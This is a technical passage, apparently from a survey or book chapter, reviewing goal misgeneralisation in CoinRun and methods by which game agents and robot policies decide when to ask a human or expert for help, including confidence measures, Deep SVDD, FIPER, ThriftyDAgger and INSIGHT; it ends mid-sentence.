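In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun by reinforcement learning, which does not use a teacher's demonstrations. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The only reward in CoinRun is 10 for getting the coin. The states that the agent visited during training take the place of demonstrations.

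A program generates the levels, so the agents practised on varied terrain, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Touching it ended the level. After training, the agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put it in random places that the character could reach, the agents still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

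Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. An agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach far worse states than the accidents an agent without them can cause.

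Their formal definition needs a way to say that a policy is pursuing a goal at all. They compare two explanations of a run τ, the full sequence of states and actions. One attributes the run to an agent with some reward function *R*, and the other to a "device", a policy *d* that follows a fixed rule and aims at nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

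The η terms are the prior probabilities of each goal and each device. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and the first probability is higher than the second on average over its runs.

Suppose a character makes ten moves, all to the right. If the only device considered moves left or right at random, it would produce that run with a probability of about 0.001. Now suppose there are five possible goals, equally likely beforehand, and that a character trying to get as far right as possible moves right nine times in ten. That goal alone contributes 0.07 to the run's total probability under goal-seeking, so goal-seeking explains the run better. Langosco and colleagues computed such probabilities in a small grid world. For the full games, they inferred the goal from the behaviour, and further tests in CoinRun supported "move right" over "go to the wall".

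Goal misgeneralisation can occur only if training is varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, and a substitute goal matches the real one during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common. The agent is more likely to adopt the substitute if it is easier to learn. For example, running right earned the coin in every training level without the network having to pick out a small object on the screen.

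A misplaced coin does not create an ambiguous state, because "go to the coin" and "go right" recommend the same route in every training level. Training therefore gives the network no reason to be unsure, and a million more levels of the same kind wouldn't change that. Different data does help, as in Young's analysis of epistemic uncertainty. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often, and a larger share helped more. But a designer has to know in advance that coins might move in order to add such levels, and help requests are meant for changes that nobody foresaw.

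Langosco and colleagues found the same fault in other games. When an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Only the proportions were new, not the objects, so a novelty detector might find this change even harder to detect than a coin in the wrong place.

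### Requests that came too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent with this fault would do better if it could ask for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each timestep it either chose its own action or asked the expert to choose one for that step.

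The right penalty for asking for help depends on the application, so the researchers did not include one and instead compared methods at equal rates of asking. If two methods both ask on a tenth of the steps, the one that reaches the coin more often is better.

They began with five measures of the agent's confidence. The policy gives each action a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and then picks an action at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for running right, 0.2 for jumping and 0.1 for going left, and the agent picks jumping. The first measure is the highest probability, 0.7, and the second is the probability of the action picked, 0.2. The third and fourth use the raw scores of those same two actions. The fifth is the entropy of the probabilities, here about 1.16 bits.

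The five measures did not differ significantly in performance, even though the raw scores keep their overall level, which softmax discards and which could carry information about novelty.

Trinh and colleagues set thresholds by recording each measure while the agent played its training levels and taking percentiles of the recorded values. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks for help whenever its confidence is as low as it was on the least confident fifth of training steps. On the levels with moved coins, the agent asked on very close to 20% of steps with that threshold, and the request rates at the other thresholds also matched their percentiles.

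That match is revealing. If the moved coins had made the agent less confident overall, more than 20% of steps would have fallen below the threshold. Hein and colleagues' image classifier did at least become somewhat less confident on unrelated pictures. In CoinRun, the total number of requests gives hardly any sign that the levels have changed. (The expert's actions also affect which states the agent reaches, so the comparison is not exact.)

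With any of the five measures, the agent still reached the coin more often when it could ask for help than when it played alone, even if it asked very rarely. But it made most of its requests at the far right wall. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, where a few steps of advice would have been enough.

Late requests can still help, probably because running past the coin is not always final. The character is still alive at the wall and the coin is still in the level, so an expert with enough time and a passable route can go back for it. In a task where the first mistake is irreversible, a request this late would not help.

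Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no practice at standing by the wall with the game still running, because in training it always touched the coin when it reached the right-hand end, which ended the level at once. Its scores there are extrapolations and may happen to be close together. On this account, both the wall and the misplaced coin are unfamiliar to the agent, but its confidence falls only at the wall. This fits better with their later conclusion that the agent has no representation of the coin.

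### A novelty detector no better than chance requests

The late requests led Trinh and colleagues to try a novelty detector, which judges the state itself rather than the agent's preferences among actions. They chose Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues had introduced in 2018. It trains a separate network φ on familiar inputs only, adjusting the weights so that its outputs for them lie as close as possible to a central point *c*. The familiar inputs then form a tight ball, and the novelty score of a new input is its distance from the centre:

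$$s(x)=\lVert \varphi(x)-c\rVert$$

The agent asks for help when the score exceeds a threshold. A network that mapped every input to *c* would make the smallest possible ball but detect nothing, so the design must prevent this.

Deep SVDD scores an input by how far its output lies from the centre of the ball, not by how close it is to the nearest training example. A new input whose output lands at the centre therefore scores zero even if no familiar input lies near that point, much as a Gaussian fitted to a ring of points is densest in the empty middle. Training also pushes the network to produce similar outputs for familiar inputs, so it may discard the coin's position if that information doesn't help.

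Trinh and colleagues trained one detector on screen images from the training levels and another on the agent's features for those images. At equal rates of asking for help, the feature detector led to clearly more coins than the confidence measures did, and the image detector led to barely more. A coin covers very few pixels, and the background, the ground colour and the monsters vary far more from level to level.

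The experiment also included an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step regardless of what was on the screen. It clearly beat the confidence measures and did about as well as the novelty detectors, whose results would have looked like a success without this comparison.

Random requests work because they are spread over the whole level. Suppose ten steps around the coin decide whether the character gets it. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps has an 89% chance of asking at least once during those ten, while an agent that asks only at the wall has no chance. One step of advice will not always be enough, since the agent takes control back immediately, but early advice can put the character on the right ledge.

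The detector that used features also asked for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the detector that used confidence therefore seems to come from the timing of its requests, and random timing would have worked just as well. Random requests had also come out ahead in one set of Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man trials. A method for deciding when to ask needs to be compared with random requests at the same rate, because almost any help from a competent expert is better than none.

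### What the agent's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the test levels to find out how much better the timing could be. At each step, a reference policy chooses between the agent's action and the expert's, and it learns by reinforcement which choice leads to the coin. One takes the screen image as input and the other takes the agent's features. A real designer couldn't train either, because that would require access to levels that are supposed to be new.

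Both did far better than every other method, including random requests. They also beat the expert playing alone, so the first agent was probably better at some of the running and jumping.

| Input to the reference policy | Share of steps with a request, coin visible | Share of steps with a request, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

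The policy that received the image asked for help only when the coin was in view, and even then the agent took almost nine in ten steps itself. The agent needs very little help if it comes at the right moment. It can handle the rest of the level alone because its skills carried over and only its goal was wrong.

The policy that had the features asked for help less often when the coin was in view than when it wasn't. When Trinh and colleagues watched it play, its requests tended to come near ledges and did not seem to depend on the coin. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so an expert who takes over there will often jump to the right place. This makes asking at ledges a good strategy for a policy that can't tell where the coin is.

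They conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin. Like the network that could not tell dogs from cats, the agent did not need this information to succeed in training, since running right earned the full reward. Every measure calculated from the agent's internal state would then fail, including its action probabilities and the distance that the better detector measured, because both come from those features.

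The evidence better supports a weaker version of that conclusion. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with the coin always at the end missed moved coins less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible, so the coin must have had some effect on what they did. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen, as Li and colleagues did with their "oracle" for novel pictures. A reference policy that doesn't use the coin may only show that ledges were easier to learn from.

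The missing coin cannot fully explain the poor timing either. The second reference policy used the same features as the detector and the confidence measures, and it did far better than both. It had learned from the test levels that ledges mattered. A detector built only from familiar data cannot learn this, and ledges were familiar anyway because the training levels had them too.

The problem with features doesn't apply to the detector on raw images, since its input does contain the coin. It probably failed for the same reason as straight-line distance between images, which is that the coin changes the picture less than the scenery does. To pick out the coin, a detector would need features that distinguish small objects even when those objects have never affected the reward. Trinh and colleagues therefore recommend working on richer representations. They also recommend working on strategies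 for asking for help that are tailored to how the agent was trained.

In this experiment, the agent used each of the expert's actions once and learned nothing from it. Confidence-Based Autonomy would instead add the action to its demonstrations and retrain the policy. Retraining might not help much if the features stayed fixed. The expert would sometimes jump to a ledge with a coin on it and sometimes run past an empty one. If both screens had the same features, the policy would receive conflicting labels for them, and the unfamiliar state would become an ambiguous one. Retraining the whole network could avoid this, because the network could then reduce its error on the conflicting labels by learning to represent the coin.

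### Nineteen environments and a charge for help

CoinRun is a single game with one planned change. To test whether any method works more generally, the same four researchers built a test suite called YRC-Bench, short for "yield or request control". In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare ten methods in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 policies.

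In each environment, an agent they call the novice learns one set of tasks and then faces a different set with an expert available.

| Suite | Environments | What the novice trains on | What it faces in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, simple grid worlds | 3 | For example, finding a key and opening a door on a 5 × 5 grid | The same task on an 8 × 8 grid |
| Procgen, video games including CoinRun | 11 | Easy levels | Hard levels |
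| CLIPort, a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | One set of objects and colours | New shapes and colour combinations |

The novices achieved less than half of the experts' scores on the test tasks.

Unlike the earlier study, the benchmark charges for help. The reward at each step is

$$r_t(\alpha)=R(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{1}\{\text{expert acts}\}\cdot\alpha\cdot\frac{\bar G_e}{\bar T_e}$$

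Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *Ḡ<sub>e</sub>* is the expert's average total reward when it plays alone, and *T̄<sub>e</sub>* is the average number of steps it takes. The factor α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty for each step on which the expert helps. Suppose the expert averages 8 points in 80 steps and α is 0.5. The novice then loses 0.05 points for each step with help, so if it collects a 10-point coin with help on 40 steps, it scores 8. If the expert made every decision for the usual 80 steps, the penalty would be 4 points, half of what the expert earns on average.

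The researchers tested each method with several penalties for asking for help, and used the area under the curve of score against penalty as its overall score. This rewards methods that do reasonably well whether the penalty is low or high. It also makes frequent asking fairly attractive, because an agent that always asks averages about half the expert's score over all penalties from 0 to 1, which is more than most of these novices could earn without help.

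Because using the expert's help carries a penalty, the threshold for requesting it matters. The designer has to set this threshold before the test, without access to the expert or the new tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it by simulating the test on the training tasks. They train a weaker copy of the novice, using half as much practice in the games, or 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for the robot arm. In the simulation, the weaker copy acts as the novice and the fully trained novice acts as the expert. They try eleven thresholds, taken from percentiles of the weaker copy's uncertainty scores, and keep the one that gives the highest total reward, after penalties.

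The rehearsal is realistic only if the weakened copy does about as badly on familiar tasks as the real novice will do on new ones, so the designer needs a rough estimate of how much performance will drop. Danesh and colleagues consider that a minimal assumption and report good results even when the two agents' performance differs by a factor of up to five. But an undertrained agent on familiar tasks differs from a well-trained agent on unfamiliar ones. The copy is uncertain because it has had too little training, whereas a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal is well trained and confident.

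Six of the ten methods used this rehearsal to set a threshold on an uncertainty score. Five of those scores were confidence measures, such as the highest probability or the gap between the two highest, and the sixth came from Deep SVDD. A seventh method asked at random with a probability chosen in rehearsal. The remaining three followed fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or decide by coin toss at every step.

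No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. As a group, the methods that used the rehearsal did better than the fixed rules in 14 environments, so the rehearsal was useful, but one of the four most successful methods was a fixed rule. Asking at random with a tuned probability was again hard to beat, and it outperformed Deep SVDD in several environments.

As in CoinRun, a reference policy trained on the test tasks with the expert present showed how much the tested methods could still improve. The tested methods came close to it in three environments but fell well short with the robot arm. On one arm task, which involved packing, the weakest reference policy scored 0.83 and the best tested method scored 0.73. On the other four arm tasks, the gap was at least 20%.

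Danesh and colleagues then looked for the weak part by replacing one component at a time. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test tasks made little difference except in CoinRun and BossFight, a combat game. Replacing the threshold rule with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. Such a rule can't trigger a request for help near ledges unless the score happens to be high there. But the network had also practised with the expert on the new tasks, so some of the gain must come from that experience, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of changing the rule.

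### Confidence against novelty detection

Deep SVDD had outperformed the confidence measures when coins were moved, but in the benchmark it did better in 2 environments, worse in 1, and tied in the other 16. Danesh and colleagues therefore recommend the confidence measures in most cases, because they require less computation.

The two results are compatible, partly because the novice faces a different kind of change. When only the coin has moved, the agent can still handle every obstacle, so nothing lowers its confidence. The benchmark's version of CoinRun goes from easy levels to hard ones, and most of the other environments also become larger or more difficult. In these environments the novice lacks some of the skills it needs, and it is more likely to be unsure which action to take when it needs help. In LavaGap, a grid world where a wrong step into lava is fatal, a confidence measure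 and a version of Deep SVDD both came close to the reference policy. In Climber, a game where the goal is to reach the top of a level, only the confidence measures matched it. According to Danesh and colleagues, the novice dealt with difficult but familiar obstacles itself and passed new arrangements of gaps to the expert.

Confidence can work as a test for unfamiliar states when the unfamiliarity makes it harder to choose an action. It fails when the agent has a well-practised but wrong response to the new state, as with the moved coin or the 40 kg box. A designer who doesn't know which kind of change is coming can't rely on it. Danesh and colleagues make a related exception to their advice, for domains where what the agent sees is known not to match what the task requires.

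The scoring also differs. The earlier study compared methods at every rate of asking, so a badly chosen threshold could not hurt any method's score. The benchmark scores each method only at the threshold chosen in the rehearsal, and CoinRun was one of the two games where a better threshold would have helped noticeably. The earlier study also showed little success for the benchmark to contradict, since Deep SVDD helped no more than random requests did when the coin was moved.

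The 16 ties are weak evidence that the two approaches are equally good. The benchmark ran Deep SVDD on the image, the novice's features and its action probabilities, alone and in every combination, which makes seven variants. The comparison uses the spread between such variants as its margin of error, so one good variant among several poor ones would widen the margin and produce a tie. A designer who could identify the good variant beforehand would use only that one.

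Deep SVDD was also at a disadvantage. It ran with a software library's default settings and learned what counts as familiar from 64 runs by the weakened novice, which is less able than the real one and may have reached different parts of the levels. In the written description of the method, the novice hands over to the expert when its score falls below the threshold. That rule works for confidence scores, but a Deep SVDD score normally rises with novelty, so the rule would send the most familiar states to the expert. This may be only a slip in the text, but anyone replicating the work should check it.

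The reference policies support the diagnosis from CoinRun on a larger scale. Danesh and colleagues trained these policies on different inputs, and in 15 of the 19 environments the best ones had access to the raw observation. The novice's features and action probabilities were generally not enough. Access to the raw observation made a negligible difference in the grid worlds, because the input is simple and the features retain most of it, but it made a large difference in several of the visually complex tasks. An agent trained only to do a task alone apparently doesn't keep all the information it needs to decide when to ask for help.

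The experts in both studies were programs that answered every request immediately, with a fixed penalty per request or none, and chose one action at a time. A person could hardly take over for only a twentieth of a second. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer handovers as a next step. These would probably change the ranking of methods, since random asking benefits from scattering brief requests over a whole level. A person would also find such requests the most annoying kind.

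Neither study tried nearest-neighbour distance, and Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector in both. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car asked for help when either a distance test or a confidence test failed, but every method in these two studies used a single score. The car's rule could have caught both the novice that hesitates at a new gap and the one that runs confidently into strange surroundings. It would still have missed the coin if the distance came from features in which the coin doesn't appear.

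## Robot arms that watch for novel scenes and scattered actions

The game agents chose from a short list of moves, so a program could read their confidence from the probability of each move. Many current policies for robot arms have no such list. They output gripper positions or joint speeds, and they plan a short sequence of movements, called a *chunk*, at a time.

These policies start with random numbers and turn them into a chunk of movements over a series of steps. A diffusion policy removes a little of the noise at each step, using the camera images as a guide. A flow-matching policy follows a learned *velocity field*, which gives the direction and speed at which the numbers change at each step. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds. Its diffusion policies took 100 steps to generate a chunk of 16 movements,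 and its flow policies took 16 steps to generate a chunk of 8. The robot carried out the first four or eight movements, took new images and generated the next chunk.

Neither method produces a probability for the finished chunk. But the noise is different each time, so a program can generate many chunks from the same state, measure how widely they scatter, and use that spread in place of classifier confidence.

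### Two scores

Variance, the obvious measure of spread, is misleading when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose a gripper has to pass an obstacle, and a program generates 32 chunks and compares where each would put the gripper one second from now. If 16 chunks put it about 9 cm to the left and 16 about 9 cm to the right, the standard deviation is about 9 cm. If the positions are instead spread evenly over the 20 cm in between, where many would hit the obstacle, it is only about 6 cm. Variance is therefore higher for two clear routes than for scattered positions, even though the scattered positions show more uncertainty.

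Römer and colleagues use entropy instead. Their system, FIPER, divides the space into cells and counts how many of the samples fall in each. For a chunk of *H* movements, the score is

$$s_{\text{action}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{c}p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

where *p<sub>i,c</sub>* is the share of samples that put the gripper in cell *c* at movement *i*. With cells 2.5 cm wide, the two tight groups have an entropy of 1 bit at that moment, and the even spread over eight cells has 3 bits. The score can't show whether the choice between the two groups is free, however. If the demonstrations went both ways because the robot lacks a sensor, and only one way is right each time, the entropy is still 1 bit.

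FIPER's other score is a novelty detector called random network distillation. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and the predictor network learns to reproduce the target's outputs on states from successful runs. The novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

$$s_{\text{novelty}}=\lVert f(z)-g(z)\rVert$$

Here *z* is the set of features the policy computes from its input, *g* is the target and *f* is the predictor. The outputs of *f* and *g* nearly match on states like those in the successful runs. They usually differ more on other states, because the predictor was not trained on them.

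The training data comes only from the policy's own successful runs, so "novel" here means unlike those runs. A dropped block can score as novel even if the block, the table and the lighting are familiar. This helps to predict failure, but the score doesn't distinguish unfamiliar scenes from familiar tasks that have started to go wrong.

The detector worked significantly better on the policy's features than on raw images. Römer and colleagues explain that the features leave out visual detail irrelevant to the policy. This helps only if the omitted detail really is irrelevant, and in CoinRun the policy's features may have left out the coin.

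FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, so one odd image doesn't set off an alarm. The version with the best results used windows of 25 and 50 steps, which covers the whole run in the shortest task.

### Thresholds from successful runs

Engineers often can't collect examples of failure, because failures damage robots and their surroundings. FIPER therefore sets its thresholds from successful runs alone, using conformal prediction.

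Suppose the program records the highest score reached in each of 50 successful runs. If another successful run happens under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the 50 recorded scores, the new run exceeds it in five of those 51 places, so the chance of a false alarm is 9.8%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

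The number of successful runs limits how strict the bound on false alarms can be. Römer and colleagues had 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only 10 for each real one. With 10, even a threshold set at the highest recorded score gives a false alarm in one of every eleven successful runs, so the bound can't be lower than 9%.

The bound applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions, so it no longer applies when the scene changes. It also doesn't limit how many failures the system will miss. FIPER's best results came from a looser threshold that has no such bound. That threshold compares the score at each step with the scores of successful runs at the same step, so every step adds a chance of a false alarm. If the chance were 5% per step and the steps were independent, a run of 12 steps would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. In the tests, this version raised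 false alarms on 35% of successful runs.

### Five tasks

Three of the tasks were simulated: pushing two blocks into boxes of matching colours, placing a block in a target area, and pushing a T-shaped object into position. On real robots, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the researchers changed the objects' sizes and positions. They also twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. This change became visible in the camera images only after the robot had put one end of the rope down.

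The table gives averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that a method catches and the share of successes that it does not flag, so chance level is 0.5. Warning time is the fraction of the longest run's length that has passed when a correct alarm sounds.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Balanced accuracy | Warning time |
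|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans: distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features | 99% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| logpZO: how improbable the features are under a learned model | 55% | 16% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| RND-A: novelty of the actions | 43% | 20% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| STAC: mismatch between successive chunks | 52% | 17% | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 89% | 55% | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| FIPER's entropy score alone | 92% | 44% | 0.74 | 0.25 |
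| FIPER, both scores | 92% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.30 |

STAC checks whether a policy's plans change from one chunk to the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that a robot may collide with its surroundings if its policy produces conflicting actions over time, even though each would have worked alone. But a policy's samples also change abruptly when it settles on one of several good routes, and STAC can wrongly flag this as a problem. It also detected fewer than half the failures in each of the three simulated tasks.

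FIPER has the best average accuracy, but in each simulated task a different baseline matched it or beat it by up to two points. It leads overall because every baseline did badly on at least one task. The evidence for combining the two scores is even weaker. In the simulated tasks, which had 1,500 test runs, the entropy score alone came within about a point of the two scores combined. Most of the gain came from the chair task, where adding the novelty score cut false alarms from 40% to 7%. That task had about a dozen successful test runs, so the improvement amounts to roughly four runs.

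The researchers also chose the window length and threshold type for FIPER and each baseline based on results from the test runs, including the failed ones. FIPER had two windows to adjust, one more than each baseline. A designer who has only successful runs couldn't choose these settings this way.

### Asking when either alarm sounds, or only when both do

FIPER predicts failure only when both scores exceed their thresholds at the same time, whereas Confidence-Based Autonomy asked for help when either test failed. Römer and colleagues require both because a policy can often cope with a novel scene, and because varied or imperfect demonstrations make the actions scatter at some moments even in successful runs.

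To see the trade-off, suppose two independent tests each give a false alarm on 5% of successful runs and catch 80% of failures.

| Rule | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 5% | 80% |
| Either test | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 1 − 0.2² = 96% |
| Both tests | 0.05² = 0.25% | 0.8² = 64% |

A robot arm's two tests are probably not independent. Both scores depend on the same image features, and a slipping block can make the scene look strange and scatter the proposed actions at once. If the two alarms always sounded together, the "both" and "either" rules would each give 5% and 80%, and the second test would add nothing. If the tests instead tended to catch different failures, "both" could catch as few as 60% of failures and "either" as many as 100%.

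Unfamiliar states and ambiguous states are likely to cause different failures. A warehouse robot that asked for help only when a state was both unfamiliar and ambiguous would not ask about the 40 kg box, because its policy gives a high-confidence action, or about the 9.6 kg box, because that box is close to the training examples.

Römer and colleagues tested both rules. The table uses the constant threshold, which has a conformal bound, while FIPER's main results use the looser step-by-step threshold.

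| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Step by step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | Step by step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

They take the 91% as support for their view that failures combine novel observations with scattered actions. But the step-by-step thresholds are so loose that at least one alarm sounds in 95% of successful runs, so two alarms together are not strong evidence of two real problems. With the stricter constant thresholds, the alarms coincided in only 59% of failures. Many failures apparently showed one sign much more clearly than the other, or showed them at different times.

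The better rule depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much work it takes to check alarms. Römer and colleagues recommend the "either" rule where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment. In a logistics centre, where a misplaced object does little harm and someone has to check every alarm, a detector that raises fewer alarms makes sense.

A second test can also be redundant. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole run so far with each demonstration in feature space, and calls a person to take over if even the closest demonstration is too far away. Adding STAC, with a warning when either detector fired, gave about the same results on four real tasks as distance alone.

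Their comparison also tested nearest-neighbour distance, which the game studies never tried. A detector that averaged the distances from the current state to its 50 nearest neighbours among the demonstrations gave false alarms on 57% of successful runs at pouring marbles, compared with 9% for the whole-run distance. A single state can be briefly unusual in a run that is going well. But the whole-run distance can react late to a small early mistake, and it can give a false alarm when a robot takes a long time over a grasp.

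The robots still failed sometimes after learning from people's corrections. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to perception, because the policy often misjudged how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held a cup. More corrections can't supply information that the policy fails to extract from its images.

### Risk as a separate reason to ask

Before FIPER, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) also combined two tests for robot arms, but its second test measured risk. The robot asks for help when a state is either novel or risky.

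The novelty measure comes from EnsembleDAgger, which Kunal Menda and colleagues introduced in 2019. The program trains several policies on different random resamples of the demonstrations and measures the variance of the actions they propose. The policies tend to agree near the demonstrations because they learned from much the same examples there, but their predictions can diverge farther away, where they had no examples to learn from.

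This disagreement can fail to reveal an ambiguous state. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each policy outputs one action and learns by minimising squared error. Steering straight ahead then gives the lowest error, so all the policies output that action. The variance is low, and the robot hits the obstacle.

An estimate of risk could catch that error. Hoque and colleagues train a network to predict whether the robot will complete its task from the current state, and define risk as

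$$\text{risk}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{K}\big]$$

where *K* is the number of steps to success, γ is slightly below 1, and a run that never succeeds contributes zero. If γ is 0.99, certain success in 20 steps gives a risk of 0.18, and a 50% chance of it gives 0.59. The network needs to know which states count as success, but it doesn't have to be very accurate, because its only use is to separate risky states from the rest.

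Risk is different from ambiguity. In one of their tasks, a robot has to thread a ring over a cylinder. The state where the ring reaches the cylinder is familiar, and the demonstrations may all agree on what to do, but a policy that is slightly off will jam the ring. An ambiguous state can be safe, for instance when there is room on both sides of an obstacle and the robot keeps to one side. Risk also falls as the policy becomes more skilled, while ambiguity caused by a missing sensor remains. In Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man trials, too, the learner's uncertain moments were seldom dangerous.

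The risk network is also learned, so it can over-generalise. Hoque and colleagues therefore rely on it only in familiar states. In a novel state, the robot asks for help whatever the estimated risk.

A supervisor sets how often the robot should ask for help. If the rate is 1%, the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited would exceed each one. The rate applies to each threshold separately, so the total can approach 2%. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to the person's own and the risk has fallen below its median, so handovers are fewer but longer.

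The researchers ran the trained policies on the ring task, first alone and then with a person available to help. They also removed each test in turn, a comparison the driving study did not include.

| Method | Successes alone | Successes with help | Human actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| A person watches and decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
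| Novelty test only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 8 |
| Risk test only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35 |
| Both tests, asking when either fires | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 44 |

Removing either test reduced the number of successes by 24. The full method's advantage over the version with only a novelty test may come partly from extra teaching, because the full method received more than five times as many human actions per run. The version with only a risk test received nearly as many human actions as the full method and still did much worse, so the evidence for adding a novelty test is stronger than the evidence for adding a risk test.

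In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game between help requests. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. The next best method that let the robots ask for help was LazyDAgger, which bases its requests on how far the robot's action is likely to differ from the person's. With it, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the participants found 21 pairs. When participants watched all three robots continuously, with no game to play, the robots also completed only 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger made about 8 requests per session and LazyDAgger about 10, and the handovers were about equally long, so much of the benefit probably came from better timing.

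They also trained a surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. When a person chose when to step in during training, the robot succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help. These results are too close to show which method is better.

Newer monitors estimate risk further ahead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on successful and failed runs, then predicts the features that a proposed action would lead to. It can warn about the current state or the result of an action the robot hasn't yet taken. Unlike FIPER, it needs failed runs for training.

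### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Some robot policies do produce probabilities. π0-FAST, a *vision-language-action model*, takes camera images and a written instruction and generates movements as a series of tokens, each with a probability, much as a language model generates text. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses these probabilities and the raw scores behind them to decide when the robot should ask for help.

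For every token, they calculate the entropy, the negative log-probability, and separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The last two treat the raw scores of the *K* leading tokens as amounts of evidence, α<sub>1</sub> to α<sub>K</sub>. The epistemic estimate is

$$EU=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

If two tokens have evidence of 1 each, their shares are equal and the epistemic estimate is 0.5. Raising the evidence to 100 each keeps the shares equal but lowers the epistemic estimate to 0.01 and raises the aleatoric estimate from 0.50 to 0.69. The epistemic estimate therefore depends on the overall level of the scores, although in CoinRun raw scores predicted the need for help no better than probabilities did.

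INSIGHT measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, then feeds all four measures into one small network that outputs a single probability that the robot needs help. The person who receives the request can't tell from it whether the state is unfamiliar or ambiguous.

Karli and colleagues trained this network on runs in which an expert had marked every step where the robot's action made no progress. On familiar kitchen tasks, it classified 89% of steps correctly. They compared the network with a conformal threshold on entropy, set to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The threshold caught 82% of those steps, but only about a third of its requests for help were necessary. A conformal threshold can limit missed failures, as here, or false alarms, as in FIPER, but it can't make an uninformative score useful.

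The step-by-step labels take experts a lot of time, so the researchers also tried labelling only whether each run succeeded. That version asked for help 0.12 times per successful run, compared with 0.71 with step-by-step labels, but it caught only 19% of the steps experts marked. In failed runs, it first asked for help around the eighth step, rather than between the fifth and sixth.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that action entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and that novel input is not a reliable sign of failure in policies trained on many tasks. Their measure, velocity-field disagreement, compares two or more flow-matching policies fine-tuned from the same starting model on the same data in different random orders. It builds on a formula for the divergence between the distributions of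 actions that two velocity fields *u*<sup>1</sup> and *u*<sup>2</sup> generate:

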